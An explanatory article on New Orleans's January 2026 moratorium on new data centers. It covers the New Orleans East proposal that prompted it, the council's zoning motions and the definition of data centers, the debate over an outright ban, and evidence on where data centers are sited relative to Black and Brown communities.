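# New Orleans's one-year ban on new data centers (January 2026)

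## The proposal in New Orleans East and the vote of January 28, 2026

On January 28, 2026, the New Orleans City Council stopped all approvals of new data centers for one year. MS Solar Grid Data had proposed to build one beside houses in New Orleans East, a large, mostly Black, mostly residential part of the city. Residents, the mayor and several council members had opposed it, and the company withdrew within hours of the vote. The halt stayed in place because the council still had to decide whether to allow data centers and, if so, how big and where. City planning staff proposed permanent rules in July 2026. The halt now runs to the middle of 2027, according to Axios' *New Orleans to consider data centers' future within city* (2026).

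### What a data center is

A data center is a room, building or group of buildings that mainly houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. These servers stream films and run chatbots, among other things. They give off a lot of heat, so data centers cool them with fans, air conditioning or liquid, and some liquid systems use large amounts of water.

The smallest data centers are small rooms or even closets where a single business keeps its servers, according to the New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Staff Report* (2026). Companies build the largest, called hyperscale data centers, for cloud computing and AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is building one called Hyperion in Richland Parish in north Louisiana (a parish is what most other states call a county). Hyperion will cover 4 million square feet and use more electricity than all of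 New Orleans.

New Orleans already has some small data centers. The planners found online listings for at least four in downtown office buildings, two belonging to Lumen, one to Cogent and one to Fogo Solutions. Other companies typically pay such centers to store and process their data. The planners tried to find out how much space and electricity the four use, but none of the operators answered. They still judged the effects to be slight, since such centers make little noise and are too small to need much power or water. They were more concerned that a floor of servers employs few people and so brings little foot traffic to the street. A Lumen spokeswoman told Axios that the company's sites are not traditional data centers and work more like airport hubs for data. The city government once had its own data center on the third floor of City Hall. Since Hurricane Ida, it has paid a company,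 DartPoints, to manage its data from Baton Rouge, with backup in Shreveport.

A neighbor who hears that a data center is coming therefore learns very little, since it could be anything from a quiet office suite to a plant that uses as much electricity as a city. Nobody outside the company ever found out where in that range the New Orleans East proposal fell.

### How land changes its zoning

New Orleans's Comprehensive Zoning Ordinance divides the city into districts and governs what owners may build in each. Owners may start some uses of land without a City Council vote. Others are conditional uses, meaning the council must approve the particular project and usually sets conditions on it. An owner whose district does not allow the intended use can ask the city to move the property into another district, which is called a rezoning or zoning map change. A text amendment changes the wording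 of the ordinance itself, so it applies well beyond one owner's land.

The City of New Orleans' *Neighborhood Participation Program For Land Use Actions* requires an applicant to hold a neighborhood meeting before applying for a zoning map change or a conditional use. The applicant first gets a contact list from the staff of the City Planning Commission, the appointed body that holds hearings and advises the council on zoning. The City of New Orleans' *NPP Land Use Action Resource Guide* (2019) tells applicants to notify the neighborhood associations on that list and the commission's staff 14 to 30 days before the meeting. It also strongly advises them to inform the district's council member, though the law does not require this. An applicant who gets any of these steps wrong must redo it before the city will accept the application, according to the City of New Orleans' *NPP Resident Resource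 Guide* (2024).

The neighborhood meeting is the first of several formal steps and does not commit the city to anything. The applicant files the application only after that meeting. The commission then holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the City Council makes the final decision. Under an older account of the procedure (City of New Orleans, 2012), the council had to decide within 120 days after an application was docketed.

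A moratorium interrupts this procedure by placing a temporary legal halt on approvals of one kind of development. New Orleans imposes one through an interim zoning district, a provisional layer of zoning that applies while the city works out permanent rules. Such a district lasts a year, and the city charter allows one extension of 180 days, according to *Louisiana Moratoria* (2026), part of an online inventory of these measures. The halt on data centers took effect when the council passed its motion in January 2026, but the planners wrote that the one-year term would begin with a later ordinance, which is presumably why the ban lasts until the middle of 2027.

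### The site and the company

MS Solar Grid Data wanted to build a data center on two plots across from houses near Interstate 10 and Read Boulevard, in an area called Little Woods. The plots were in a single-family residential district, and the company wanted the city to rezone them as commercial. Its letter inviting neighbors to a meeting described the project as a "two-phase commercial technology data center", according to *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year*, a Verite News report carried by the broadcaster WTOP.

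Most residents of New Orleans East are African American or Vietnamese American, as the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a group that campaigns on utility bills, noted in its *Statement on Data Centers in New Orleans* (2026). Many residents and advocates believe that developers have long sent the area projects that other neighborhoods would refuse, which shaped how people received the news. The area is mostly in Council District E, which Jason Hughes represents.

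The company dates to early 2024, according to state business records, and described itself on its website as a builder of solar-powered data centers. Its chief executive, James Ramsey III, did not immediately respond when Verite News asked him about the proposal and the ban. WWL-TV reporters found the company's listed phone number disconnected and got no reply to their emails, according to Hoodline's *Moreno Goes To War Over New Orleans East Data Center Deal* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the station's reporting.

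The company never disclosed how much electricity and water the project would use or how large the buildings would be. *Louisiana Moratoria* identified no figure in megawatts, the usual measure of a data center's power demand. About the only public number was the developer's promise of 30 to 40 permanent jobs, which Canal Street Beat's *New Orleans City Council Imposes Moratorium on Data-Center Development* (2026) repeated. On the day of the vote, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, which opposed the project, was still trying to find out what the company was planning. Opponents therefore based their warnings about strained grids and heavy water use on data centers elsewhere. Their reasoning may have been sound, but nobody could check it against this project.

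The company's wording also raised a legal difficulty. It described the project as a "prefabricated office building for computers", according to WWL-TV reporting cited in Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban*. The zoning ordinance had rules for offices but, in January 2026, none for data centers. A developer might therefore apply for permits under another category and call the building an office with computers in it, according to WWNO's *New Orleans City Council bans data center development for a year* (2026). The city's chief zoning official took the stricter view that, because the ordinance did not cover data centers, the city would need a text amendment to define them and say where they could go. On that reading, rezoning the site from residential to commercial would not have been enough for MS Solar Grid Data. The company left before anyone tested that interpretation.

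Accounts differ on how much paperwork the company had filed. Robert Rivers, the executive director of the City Planning Commission, told the council on January 28 that the commission had received no proposal or application from the developer. WWL radio reported that morning, in Audacy's *Moreno staunchly opposed to data center construction*, that the company had filed documents for the two properties with a different office, the Department of Safety and Permits. Six months later, the Alliance for Affordable Energy wrote in *AAE's recommendations for Data Center Guidelines in New Orleans* (2026) that a rezoning request had come before the commission. Rivers was best placed to know, and his account fits the order of steps that the city requires. Most likely, the company filed some preliminary papers with Safety and Permits, held its neighborhood meeting, and never applied for rezoning.

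### From the December meeting to the vote

The company held that meeting in December 2025. Over the following weeks, word of the plan spread through neighbors and then the press. On January 22, Janeé Robinson, a longtime resident, started an online petition, *Stop the data center development in New Orleans East* (2026). She complained that letters had gone only to households directly facing the site, and she accused the newly elected mayor, Helena Moreno, of allowing the proposal to go ahead.

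Moreno effectively responded on January 25 with an Instagram video, saying that she opposed the project and had first heard of it from a newspaper article. The notice rules make it plausible that she learned of it that way. An applicant at this stage has to notify the planning staff but doesn't have to tell even the district's council member. If MS Solar Grid Data followed the rules, someone in city government knew about the meeting beforehand, but the mayor's office might not have.

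By then Louisianans had seen what a data center could involve. WWNO counted more than 20 in planning or under construction across the state. The price of Meta's Hyperion had risen from $10 billion to $27 billion, and the utility Entergy planned to build three power plants to supply it. WTOP reported that vehicle crashes around the site in Richland Parish had risen by 600 percent since work began. This helps explain why a letter about two residential plots became a citywide matter in a few weeks, but it did not show what would happen at Read Boulevard, where the company had announced nothing on a comparable scale.

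On January 26 the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice (2026), a New Orleans organization that has worked on pollution in Black communities since 1992, declared its firm opposition. Its founder, Beverly Wright, whose family settled in New Orleans East sixty-five years ago, warned of higher water and electricity bills and of risks to health. The center also called on Hughes and Moreno to keep their campaign promises to the East. Moreno had already declared her opposition, and Hughes told the council two days later that he was "staunchly opposed".

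The council met in special session at City Hall at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, January 28. The agenda, the New Orleans City Council's *Special Meeting of the City Council* (2026), listed two motions on data centers, both from Hughes and the council president, JP Morrell, and a resolution on payroll for the police and fire departments. One motion directed the City Planning Commission to consider how the zoning ordinance should define and treat data centers. The other began the interim zoning district and the halt on approvals.

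Nobody from MS Solar Grid Data attended. Dawn Hebert, president of the East New Orleans Neighborhood Advisory Committee, asked whether Ramsey was in the room and said the company had not answered calls. Most of the argument that morning was among opponents of the project. Some residents and the local chapter of the Sierra Club distrusted the council's method and quarreled with Morrell and Hughes about it. A few speakers defended data centers.

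The motions passed 6-0. The council has seven members, so one did not vote, but public accounts don't identify which one. WWNO reported the tally without names, and the press release from the New Orleans City Council (2026) included approving statements from all seven members but no roll call. The vote took place on January 28, since the council issued the release that day and referred to a meeting held the same day. Some outlets got the date wrong, including Canal Street Beat, which put the meeting on January 29.

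A few hours after the meeting, the developer withdrew what WWNO called his "zoning permit", citing the council's motions. Since no rezoning application had reached the commission, the phrase probably refers to the papers at Safety and Permits. The company said it would build in another parish, according to WRNO's *New Orleans City Council Bans Development Of Data Centers* (2026). The vote ended an active proposal, but the Tulane Hullabaloo later placed the cancellation before the vote, which would make the ban look like a precaution against future projects only.

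The proposal would probably have failed even without the moratorium. It needed a rezoning, which required the council's final approval, and the mayor, the district's council member and several other members already opposed it. But an ordinary refusal would have applied only to two plots in Little Woods, not to a developer who already owned commercial land elsewhere in the city and asked for permission to open an office full of computers. The moratorium covered that developer too, which is why the dispute outlasted the company that started it.

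By the evening of January 28, people in New Orleans were divided into three groups. The council, supported by Moreno, wanted to stop approvals immediately, define data centers in the zoning ordinance and then use that definition to block them. The Sierra Club's Delta Chapter and a number of residents wanted an immediate, outright ban, and feared that defining data centers in the ordinance would give a later developer a way to get one approved. MS Solar Grid Data and a handful of supporters, including Frank Scurlock, wanted the city to allow data centers for the jobs and investment they expected to follow. Audacy's *New Orleans City Council puts temporary pause on data centers* includes Scurlock's remarks to the council.

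## The council's case: stop approvals, define data centers, then block them

JP Morrell, the council president, told the January meeting that New Orleans had to write rules for data centers because it meant to forbid them. "In order to ban data centers you have to define them," he said, according to WTOP.

He reasons that zoning officials work from a list of named uses, so they must either refuse an unlisted use or fit it under the nearest name. A building full of servers can look like an office from the street, and MS Solar Grid Data had already described its project as an office building for computers. An official who wanted to refuse it would have had to explain why it was not an office, with no wording in the ordinance to cite. A definition of data centers gives officials that wording and lets the council prohibit any project that fits it, whatever the developer calls it.

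The council could not permanently ban data centers on January 28 because it may not change the text of the zoning ordinance until the City Planning Commission has made a recommendation, as the commission's staff noted in July. Developers who heard that a ban was coming would have had good reason to apply in the meantime, so the council wanted to freeze approvals first. Morrell said the aim was to define data centers quickly and then block them. He told the meeting that the whole council and Mayor Helena Moreno opposed data centers, so the work ahead was essentially to build the legal framework for a prohibition, WWNO reported.

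The best evidence for his loophole is that at least four data centers operate downtown, though the city's zoning ordinance had no category for them. The city presumably approved them as offices or something similar. But all four are small centers in ordinary office buildings, and nobody has shown that a large one could have been approved the same way. Even if a permit clerk missed what the building was for, Entergy New Orleans, the city's electric utility, would probably notice, because a large data center needs far more electricity than an office and the utility reviews requests for new load to determine whether it can meet them.

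The city's chief zoning official had already concluded that the zoning ordinance did not provide for data centers and that nobody could open one without a text amendment. If that was right, data centers were already barred and the council's ban was unnecessary. The council could fairly respond with a more modest but stronger case than the one Morrell made at the meeting. The conclusion was only one official's interpretation, and a successor might read the ordinance differently or an applicant could contest the reading. Writing the definition into law would remove that risk.

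### The lesson of short-term rentals

Morrell said he wanted to avoid repeating the city's experience with short-term rentals, according to Axios. New Orleans regulated them only after they had become widespread, and a long legal fight followed.

The council's agendas suggest how long such a fight can last. In September 2023, Morrell, Moreno (then a council member) and two colleagues introduced an ordinance and two motions on short-term rentals. The New Orleans City Council's *Regular Meeting of the City Council* (2026), the agenda for June 24, 2026, still listed all three, with a request to postpone them again until July. Other measures may have superseded them by then, but the legal dispute was still active that month. The council scheduled a closed session for its June 4 meeting on a federal lawsuit that Airbnb and several other plaintiffs had brought against the city, according to that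 day's agenda, also titled New Orleans City Council's *Regular Meeting of the City Council* (2026).

The comparison shows that a use is easier to restrict before people have invested in it. Once they have bought houses and built businesses around it, a new restriction costs them money and gives them a reason to sue. When the council acted in January 2026, no developer had approval to build a new data center in New Orleans, and the only known applicant had not yet requested a rezoning.

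Short-term rentals are a poor guide to how fast data centers might spread. An owner can turn a house into a short-term rental without building anything, and the neighbors may be the first to notice, whereas a data center beside homes needs a rezoning, a building and a large electrical connection. The precedent supports writing rules early, but it is weaker evidence that the city faced an emergency.

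One of the 2023 motions also fits awkwardly with Morrell's slogan. He and his colleagues proposed to eliminate non-commercial short-term rentals by deleting them from the zoning ordinance as a defined use, along with every reference to them. A companion motion would have created an interim zoning district to prohibit such rentals in the meantime. Morrell therefore backed a permanent ban that would have worked by removing a definition, although the temporary ban had to name what it prohibited.

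### A city short of land

Morrell's other main argument to the meeting was that New Orleans has limited land and very little industrial space, and is not "a sprawling, 700-mile parish". He argued that a data center or cryptocurrency mine anywhere in the city would harm people's livelihoods. He also said that the city welcomed technology and investment but did not want to be a testing ground for new technology, especially because its water was so precious.

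The land argument is that a data center would take up industrial land and employ few people. The city's master plan sets that land aside for the port, shipping, manufacturing and other uses that provide jobs. The largest data centers also need a lot of room. Meta's Hyperion, for example, will have about 92 acres of floor space. WTOP, citing Tulane Water Law, reported that data centers' demand for land, energy and water makes rural areas a better fit.

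Morrell's claim that New Orleans is uniquely unsuitable is harder to accept. Seattle is short of land too. The New Orleans planners say four companies had apparently approached that city's electric utility about building five large data centers there before its council passed a moratorium in June 2026. This example supports Morrell by suggesting that a crowded city can't rely on developers to stay away, but it also shows that New Orleans's problem is common.

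The shortage of industrial land is also a better reason to refuse a huge data center than a small one. A company that rents half a floor of an empty office tower uses no industrial land. The New Orleans East project would not have used any either, because its two plots were in a residential district. The council had to rely on its other objections to projects like these, about electricity, water and the effect on neighbors.

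### What the other members said

In the City Council's press release, all seven members supported the halt but gave different reasons. Matthew Willard, the vice president, cited the rising cost of electricity and the amount of water data centers use. Lesli Harris said companies often put them in Black and Brown communities, where they harm health, the environment and the local economy. Jason Hughes wanted to close gaps in the zoning code and promised to insist that residents be involved before any change. At the meeting, he had warned people not to put in his constituents' backyards what they would not accept in their own.

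The remaining members seemed more interested in regulating data centers than in banning them. Freddie King wanted the city to study data centers as a whole and decide deliberately. Eugene Green wanted time to put safeguards in place. Aimee McCarron opposed the New Orleans East project but also spoke of guidance for future projects and "carefully balancing economic interests". Morrell himself wrote that the city too often reacts to a technology after it has reached the neighborhoods.

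All seven members supported a pause and shared at least some of the residents' worries. None promised a permanent ban in these statements, although Morrell had told the meeting that unanimous opposition made the outcome close to certain. Members may simply have been careful, since announcing a decision before the public hearings would make those hearings look like a formality.

Some allies outside the council also expected the city to stop short of a total ban. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice (DSCEJ 2026) called the vote a small victory and commended the council for listening. It said the pause gave the city time to assess the effects on neighborhoods and to "establish appropriate nonresidential zoning", which implies that data centers might be acceptable away from homes. It also warned that a moratorium was not a solution.

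### What the two motions did

Through Motion M-26-62, the council told the City Planning Commission to hold a public hearing on changing the zoning ordinance. The commission was to consider how to define data centers and related uses, whether to make them "permitted or conditional in any zoning district", and what standards to set for such things as density, soundproofing and safety.

The motion's wording is odd for a measure whose sponsor wanted a ban. It listed permitted uses and conditional uses, which need the council's approval, but not prohibition. The commission could still answer that data centers belonged in no district, but soundproofing standards are useful only if someone builds one. Some residents called this a back door, and in July the planning staff did propose allowing smaller data centers case by case while banning the largest.

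Motion M-26-63 dealt with the period before permanent rules. The council asked the commission to consider a citywide Data Center Interim Zoning District. Under it, New Orleans would not issue data centers occupational licenses, which businesses need to open, or otherwise permit them to operate. This would prevent a developer from getting a permit for an office building and then running a data center inside it.

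It may seem strange that a request for a hearing could stop anything on the same day. New Orleans in effect imposes an interim district in two stages:

1. The council adopts a motion, and the city immediately stops issuing approvals for the use in question.
2. The planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, the council votes on it, and the council then passes an ordinance that writes the district into Article 19 of the zoning ordinance.

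The planners confirmed in July that the halt had been in effect since the council passed its motion. *Louisiana Moratoria* recorded an active hold on permits in late April, when the district was still a proposal before the commission.

Morrell was using a standard tool when he paired a study with a halt. The New Orleans City Planning Commission's *City Planning Commission Public Hearing Notice* (2026) lists both data center motions for a hearing on March 24, along with another pair from the council about apartment buildings near Holiday Drive and General De Gaulle Drive. One of those proposals would set lasting rules requiring a mix of uses there, and the other would temporarily prohibit apartment buildings without enough ground-floor space for other uses. The similar pairing counts somewhat against the suspicion that Morrell chose the procedure to help a data center along.

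The study took much longer than officials estimated in January, when they expected the commission to report within two months and the whole process to take four or five. In April the council gave the planners six more months to work out the permanent rules. The planners formed a working group with Entergy, the Sewerage and Water Board, the council's own utility staff and two city departments, which met in May, June and July. The planning staff finished their report on July 21. The delay is a good reason to have stopped approvals first, because developers would otherwise have had at least six months to apply under the old wording.

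A local government can write rules without halting approvals. In St. Charles Parish, upriver from New Orleans, council members proposed a twelve-month moratorium on data centers, shortened it to eight months, and rejected it 5 to 3 on April 6, 2026. The parish president indicated that a zoning ordinance on data centers would still come back for consideration. But the parish's official minutes mention no specific project, while in New Orleans a developer had already met with neighbors.

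### What counts as a data center

The interim district has its own definition of a data center, which covers any "physical room, building, facility, or group of facilities" designed and used mainly to house and run computer servers, network equipment or data storage, along with the associated power and cooling equipment. The purpose must be to process, store, manage, transmit or distribute digital data. The definition lists examples, including centers that rent space to many customers and hyperscale centers, and also covers any facility that works in a similar way.

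Because the definition uses the word "room", it can apply to part of a building. If a developer puts up a building with offices on three floors and servers on the fourth, it might be fair to call the building an office, but the room full of servers would still be a data center. The same reasoning applies to the developer with an "office building for computers".

The ban exempts only server rooms and telecommunications rooms that are accessory, meaning that they serve another main use on the site, and that occupy less than 2,000 square feet. A law firm can therefore add a 500-square-foot server room for its own files, but a company that rents out servers cannot add a room of the same size, because the servers are its main business. A hospital cannot add a 3,000-square-foot server room, even if it uses the room only for patient records.

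WWNO reported that the measure also covers server farms and cryptocurrency mining, in which computers use a lot of electricity to run calculations that earn new digital coins. The definition does not mention cryptocurrency. It lists "data mining facilities", a phrase that usually refers to searching large amounts of data for patterns. The phrase is careless in a text meant to leave no room for argument, but it probably makes no practical difference, since a cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that process digital data and would fall under the general wording.

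A data center's power source doesn't change its zoning classification either. MS Solar Grid Data advertised solar-powered data centers, and at least one person suggested to the planners that alternative energy might justify a separate category. The planners found no city with such a category. They also noted a 2005 zoning interpretation under which a building's energy source doesn't affect how its use is classified.

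Apart from the accessory exemption, the halt has no minimum size, so it covers even a small server suite downtown. This makes it stricter than some others. In January 2026, Madison, Wisconsin, halted only data centers larger than 10,000 square feet that were the main use of a property. Seattle's moratorium applies only to data centers above a threshold that the New Orleans planners put at about 16 to 18 megawatts.

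Banning data centers of every size was sensible in January. The council did not know how big the New Orleans East project would be, and if the ban had covered only centers above a certain size, the company could have proposed one just below it. The ban also blocked small centers of a kind that the city's planners later found nearly harmless, though no company is known to have complained of losing such a project.

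The planners say the halt applies to new data centers. Taken literally, its refusal to permit the "operation" of data centers could also cover those already downtown, but nobody in city government appears to have suggested closing them.

### Appeals

The interim district must include an appeals process. When several people at the January meeting objected that an appeal could end in an approved data center, Morrell replied that city law requires the council to provide the process and that it did not create a back door. The official summary of the motion does not mention appeals, including who would hear them or what an applicant would have to prove.

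The requirement makes some sense, because a citywide halt will eventually catch someone the council never meant to stop, such as the hospital with the large server room, and an appeal gives that applicant an alternative to court. It also makes "ban" slightly too strong a word, since the city will refuse every new data center unless the applicant wins an exception.

New Orleans has other interim districts that are much less strict. In the one for transient lodging, which covers hotels and short-term rentals, the council still routinely considers individual projects, while data center developers can only appeal. The council's June 4 agenda included three downtown hotels and several short-term rentals in the lodging district. The planning commission had recommended approving some of the rentals, including two in boathouses on Lake Pontchartrain, and denying others.

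### When the year begins and ends

Sources differ on when the one-year ban begins. The New Orleans City Council's agenda for January 28 described a prohibition lasting one year "from the date of adoption of this Motion", which would end on January 28, 2027. The planning staff wrote in July that an ordinance would begin the one-year moratorium. Axios reported after the planning commission's late July meeting that the moratorium would not expire until the middle of 2027, which fits the planners' account.

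Council records list the proposal for the interim district as Zoning Docket 037/26. By June 4 the planning commission had recommended approval, and the council had until July 20 to act. A motion from Morrell and Hughes to approve the district, M-26-264, was before the council on June 24. A search of council records did not find the motion's result, or the number, date or vote of the ordinance that should have followed.

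The routine items in the New Orleans City Council's *Regular Meeting of the City Council* (2026), for the next meeting on July 9, included ordinances from two older zoning dockets, both introduced five weeks earlier, but none on data centers. If the council approved the district on June 24 and the ordinance moved at a similar pace, it would have passed in late July or August 2026, and the one-year ban would end in the same months of 2027.

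The planners' explanation is better than another calculation that gives nearly the same end date. Section 3-126 of the City Charter lets the council extend an interim district once, by 180 days. If the year began with the January motion and the council used the extension, the halt would end on July 27, 2027. But there is no sign that the council has extended the district. The six months it granted in April were for the planners' study of permanent rules, which is a separate docket.

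The halt began on January 28, 2026, and will most likely last about eighteen months, although nearly everyone calls it a one-year ban. If the council also uses its extension, the halt could last until around the beginning of 2028.

The gap between the two dates could matter in court. Hughes told residents in January that interim districts are limited to a single year. A developer who applies in February 2027 could argue that the year began with the motion and is over. The city would answer that the year began with the ordinance, which normally carries more weight than a motion, but that argument works only if the council actually passed an ordinance.

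## The case for an immediate permanent ban

Some of the strongest opponents of the New Orleans East project were unhappy with the vote that stopped it because they wanted an immediate permanent ban.

The most outspoken were Osarumwense Adun, who had campaigned against the motions in the days before the meeting, and Angelle Bradford Rosenberg, who chairs the Delta Chapter, the Sierra Club's Louisiana branch. Bradford Rosenberg has given talks about Meta's data center in north Louisiana, including one to ten people at the Richland Parish library, according to Richland Today's *Residents seek transparency during Sierra Club meeting*.

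Other opponents asked for less than a permanent ban or had different complaints. Dawn Hebert of the East New Orleans Neighborhood Advisory Committee complained mainly about the developer's absence, and told the council that the noise and the demand for energy and water would affect the homes next to the site. Press reports don't record her objecting to a temporary ban. Janeé Robinson had petitioned the city to halt the project until it had consulted all of New Orleans East, which is close to what the council did.

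### A definition that a later council could use

Adun told the council that it was "paving a pathway" for a data center once the interim district ended, WTOP reported. Once the zoning ordinance lists data centers as a land use, the city has to decide where, if anywhere, to allow them, and this council or a later one could choose to allow them somewhere. Bradford Rosenberg also feared that defining data centers and setting standards for them could end up letting them in.

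Morrell answered that the city could not ban what it had not defined. But a definition alone does little to help a developer. A future council that wanted data centers could add them to the ordinance whether or not an earlier council had defined them, and it would need a recommendation from the planning commission either way. It could also repeal a ban, so no council can guarantee the permanence the critics wanted.

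Their argument is much stronger if the city makes data centers a conditional use, because a developer then needs the council to approve only one project, not change the law for the whole city. A council member who would never vote to allow data centers citywide might vote for one that came with jobs and a promise to pay for new power lines. This fear had some basis, since the council's motion mentioned conditional uses but not prohibition.

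The council could have removed most of that fear by asking the planners to define data centers and consider prohibiting them in every district. This would still have given Morrell the definition he wanted. News reports of the meeting don't mention anyone suggesting this, and the council kept arguing about whether to define data centers at all.

Campaigners in Minneapolis also wanted a ban. In November 2026 the city council narrowly voted to require its own approval for every new data center, which was the campaigners' second choice, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). A city can end up with case-by-case approval even when some council members are campaigning for a ban. Austin went further in August, when its council began the process of banning large data centers, according to Bingamon's *Council Begins Process of Banning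 Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026).

### The quarrel over appeals

Critics also feared that a developer could win approval during the ban through an appeal. Morrell replied that city law required an appeals process, but the critics were right that this created an exception to the ban. To win an appeal, a developer would still have had to persuade a city whose mayor and council had publicly opposed data centers.

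Hughes told Bradford Rosenberg that her organization had created much of the public's confusion. He said several people "armed with misinformation" had called him the day before, and that 95 percent of them had been in touch with the Sierra Club. She disagreed and said she had already explained her concern about appeals. After Morrell called her obstinate, she said the council members were "being jerks" and went back to her seat, WWNO reported.

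The Delta Chapter said afterwards that its concerns remained. It accused officials of berating residents and volunteers who disagreed about process, and said it had followed data center policy since before some council members knew about the project in the East.

Hughes and Morrell had a fair complaint if callers believed the motions would approve a data center. But Bradford Rosenberg was asking about the consequences of a procedure the council had chosen, and calling her question misinformation did not answer it.

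### Whether the city needed a year of study

Bradford Rosenberg also asked why the council did not simply ban data centers, and why it needed a year to study environmental harms that a growing body of research already documented.

The council had a good legal answer to the first question, since it needed the planning commission's recommendation before acting. In her second question, she partly misdescribed the motions, which asked for zoning rules and did not order a year of environmental research. But council members had encouraged the misunderstanding. In the council's press release, Morrell said the commission would study the potential impacts of an AI data center in New Orleans East, and Lesli Harris said the city would study data centers' "true impact".

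Someone who accepts all the research on harms would still have to decide which buildings to prohibit. Evidence about a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts is of little use in judging a floor of servers in a downtown office tower. The city therefore has a reason to study the rules, though perhaps not for a year.

After the vote, the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice called for more study, including comprehensive environmental and health assessments, and for consultation that put the most affected residents first. It also asked the city to prohibit industrial facilities in residential areas and to invest in the community. So two of the project's best-known environmental opponents disagreed about how the city should use the year.

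### What happens when the ban ends

Residents told the council that they would face the same problem again when the year ended. The Deep South Center said that a moratorium was not a solution and promised to press for permanent protection and watch for attempts to weaken it.

Hughes called the vote "a major first step", and officials expected permanent rules well before the ban ended. That reply was reasonable in January, but the residents' worry became harder to dismiss as work on the rules fell behind schedule.

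If the halt ended without new rules, whether New Orleans allowed data centers would again depend on one official's reading of the old ordinance.

A temporary ban also requires more effort from opponents of data centers than a permanent one. They have to keep attending hearings and reading drafts, mostly as volunteers, while a developer can wait and apply later. But the halt made MS Solar Grid Data leave within hours, so it did much more for residents near Read Boulevard than delay the dispute.

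### Are data centers often placed in Black and Brown communities?

For many residents, the argument about procedure was also about race. Environmental justice is the principle that no community should bear an unfair share of pollution and other environmental burdens because of its residents' race or income. Harris applied it to data centers when she said companies often place them in Black and Brown communities. The coalition MediaJustice goes further and accuses technology companies of deliberately choosing Southern towns with large Black populations that lack the power to resist, according to The Lens' *Data centers spark fears of a ‘Digital Cancer Alley’ in Louisiana*.

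There is some evidence for Harris's claim. Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, looked at 550 data centers that environmental agencies regulate, just under 10 percent of all American data centers. About 4 million people live within a mile of them, and these areas tend to have more people of color than the national median, but don't usually have more poor people. The air there is also dirtier than the median, but Hampton and Nost measured pollution from all sources, so the data centers may not be the cause.

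The group Front and Centered mapped 81 data centers in Washington State and found that more than half were in the census tracts with the highest proportions of people of color, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State’s Data Centers*.

The broadest evidence points in different directions depending on the period. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, matched data centers across the country with the census tracts around them. They concluded that companies do not systematically put data centers in poorer or less White places. Their averages are as follows:

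| Opening date | Non-Hispanic White share, tracts with these data centers | Non-Hispanic White share, other tracts | Median income, tracts with these data centers | Median income, other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2023 | 50% | 58% | $95,216 | $85,646 |
| 2024–2025 | 55% | 58% | $112,908 | $85,681 |
| 2026–2030 (planned) | 60% | 58% | $91,608 | $85,678 |

Data centers that opened by 2023 therefore give Harris's claim some support. The smaller gap for 2024 and 2025 could easily be due to chance, and the planned data centers are in slightly Whiter places than average. Companies are also moving into the countryside, which probably explains part of the change.

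These figures can't test her wording exactly because they combine Asian residents with Black and Latino ones and compare host neighborhoods with the whole country. The older data centers are mostly in urban areas, which tend to be more diverse, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for building in cities. A better test would compare neighborhoods within the same city.

Other evidence for the claim is weaker than it sounds. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited a national study that found that nearly half of data centers are in census tracts above the median for social vulnerability, a measure that includes poverty and low education. But half of all tracts are above the median, so random placement would produce about the same result.

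Companies may choose data center sites simply because power is available there. New York University researchers who studied 4,283 data centers found that local generating capacity was the strongest predictor of their location, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Inside the Urban Machine*. Closed coal plants also attract developers because the power lines are still there. This weakens the accusation that companies choose sites because of residents' race, but it would not comfort people whose neighborhood got the old power plant and then gets the data center too.

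The four data centers that planners found in New Orleans are downtown, so the city has no history of putting them in Black neighborhoods. The environmental justice case against the Read Boulevard project has to be based on what else companies and officials have put in New Orleans East.

### Earlier fights in New Orleans East

The complaint that New Orleans East gets what other neighborhoods refuse is old. The Deep South Center for Environmental Justice's *Vote No to Dumping in New Orleans East* (2018) urged the council to reject three plans that it said would make the area an industrial dumping ground. Two other disputes left a clearer record.

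In 2006, during the rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, the city used part of Michoud, at the far eastern end of the area, as a landfill for storm debris without consulting residents. Thousands of Vietnamese refugees protested alongside other residents and environmental groups, and the city stopped the dumping that August, according to National Geographic's *Meet The Refugees Fighting for the Future of New Orleans*. The case supports the claim that officials treated the East as a place for waste, but it also shows that residents could get the city to reverse a decision.

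They lost the next big fight, over a gas-fired power plant that Entergy proposed in Michoud, about two miles from the largely Vietnamese neighborhood of Village de l'Est. The plant would have seven engines and a capacity of 128 megawatts. DeSmog's *New Orleans Approves Natural Gas Power Plant Despite Environmental Racism* (2018) reported that the council's energy consultants concluded the plant would help prevent outages and was in the city's best interest. Opponents pointed out that failures of poles and wires had caused nearly all of the previous year's outages.

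When a council committee met to consider the plant in February 2018, guards kept out people wearing "No Gas Plant" shirts for almost three hours, saying the room was full, but continued to admit people in suits. The committee approved the plant 4-1, and the full council approved it 6-1 on March 8.

The Lens then discovered that some of the plant's supporters were actors paid between $60 and $200, according to Earthjustice's *At Power Plant Approval Meeting, Paid Actors Spoke*. Entergy said a contractor had paid them. The council later voted 7-0 to fine the company $5 million but let the work continue, according to Audacy's *New Orleans City Council fines Entergy $5 million*. In a Sierra Club (2018) press release, a lawyer for the plant's opponents called such a fine "a slap on the wrist". In June 2019 a district judge ruled that the council had broken the state's Open Meetings Law by locking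 residents out, and that it had to reconsider the plant, according to Earthjustice's *Judge Sides With New Orleans Residents in Fight Against Dirty Gas Plant*.

The gas plant replaced an older power plant in Michoud, and officials said it would use much less water and pollute less, WWL-TV reported. That makes it weaker evidence of a new burden on the East than its opponents sometimes suggest, but it is still a very good reason to distrust public hearings. Anyone who stood in that hallway in 2018 had reason to doubt Morrell's 2026 assurance that the public would have plenty of chances to take part.

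The Agriculture Street Landfill, another well-known case, is an old city dump in the Desire neighborhood that became a housing area in the 1970s and 1980s and a federal cleanup site in 1994, according to the City of New Orleans' *Agriculture Street Landfill Superfund Site*. Because of its location, it is not part of this history.

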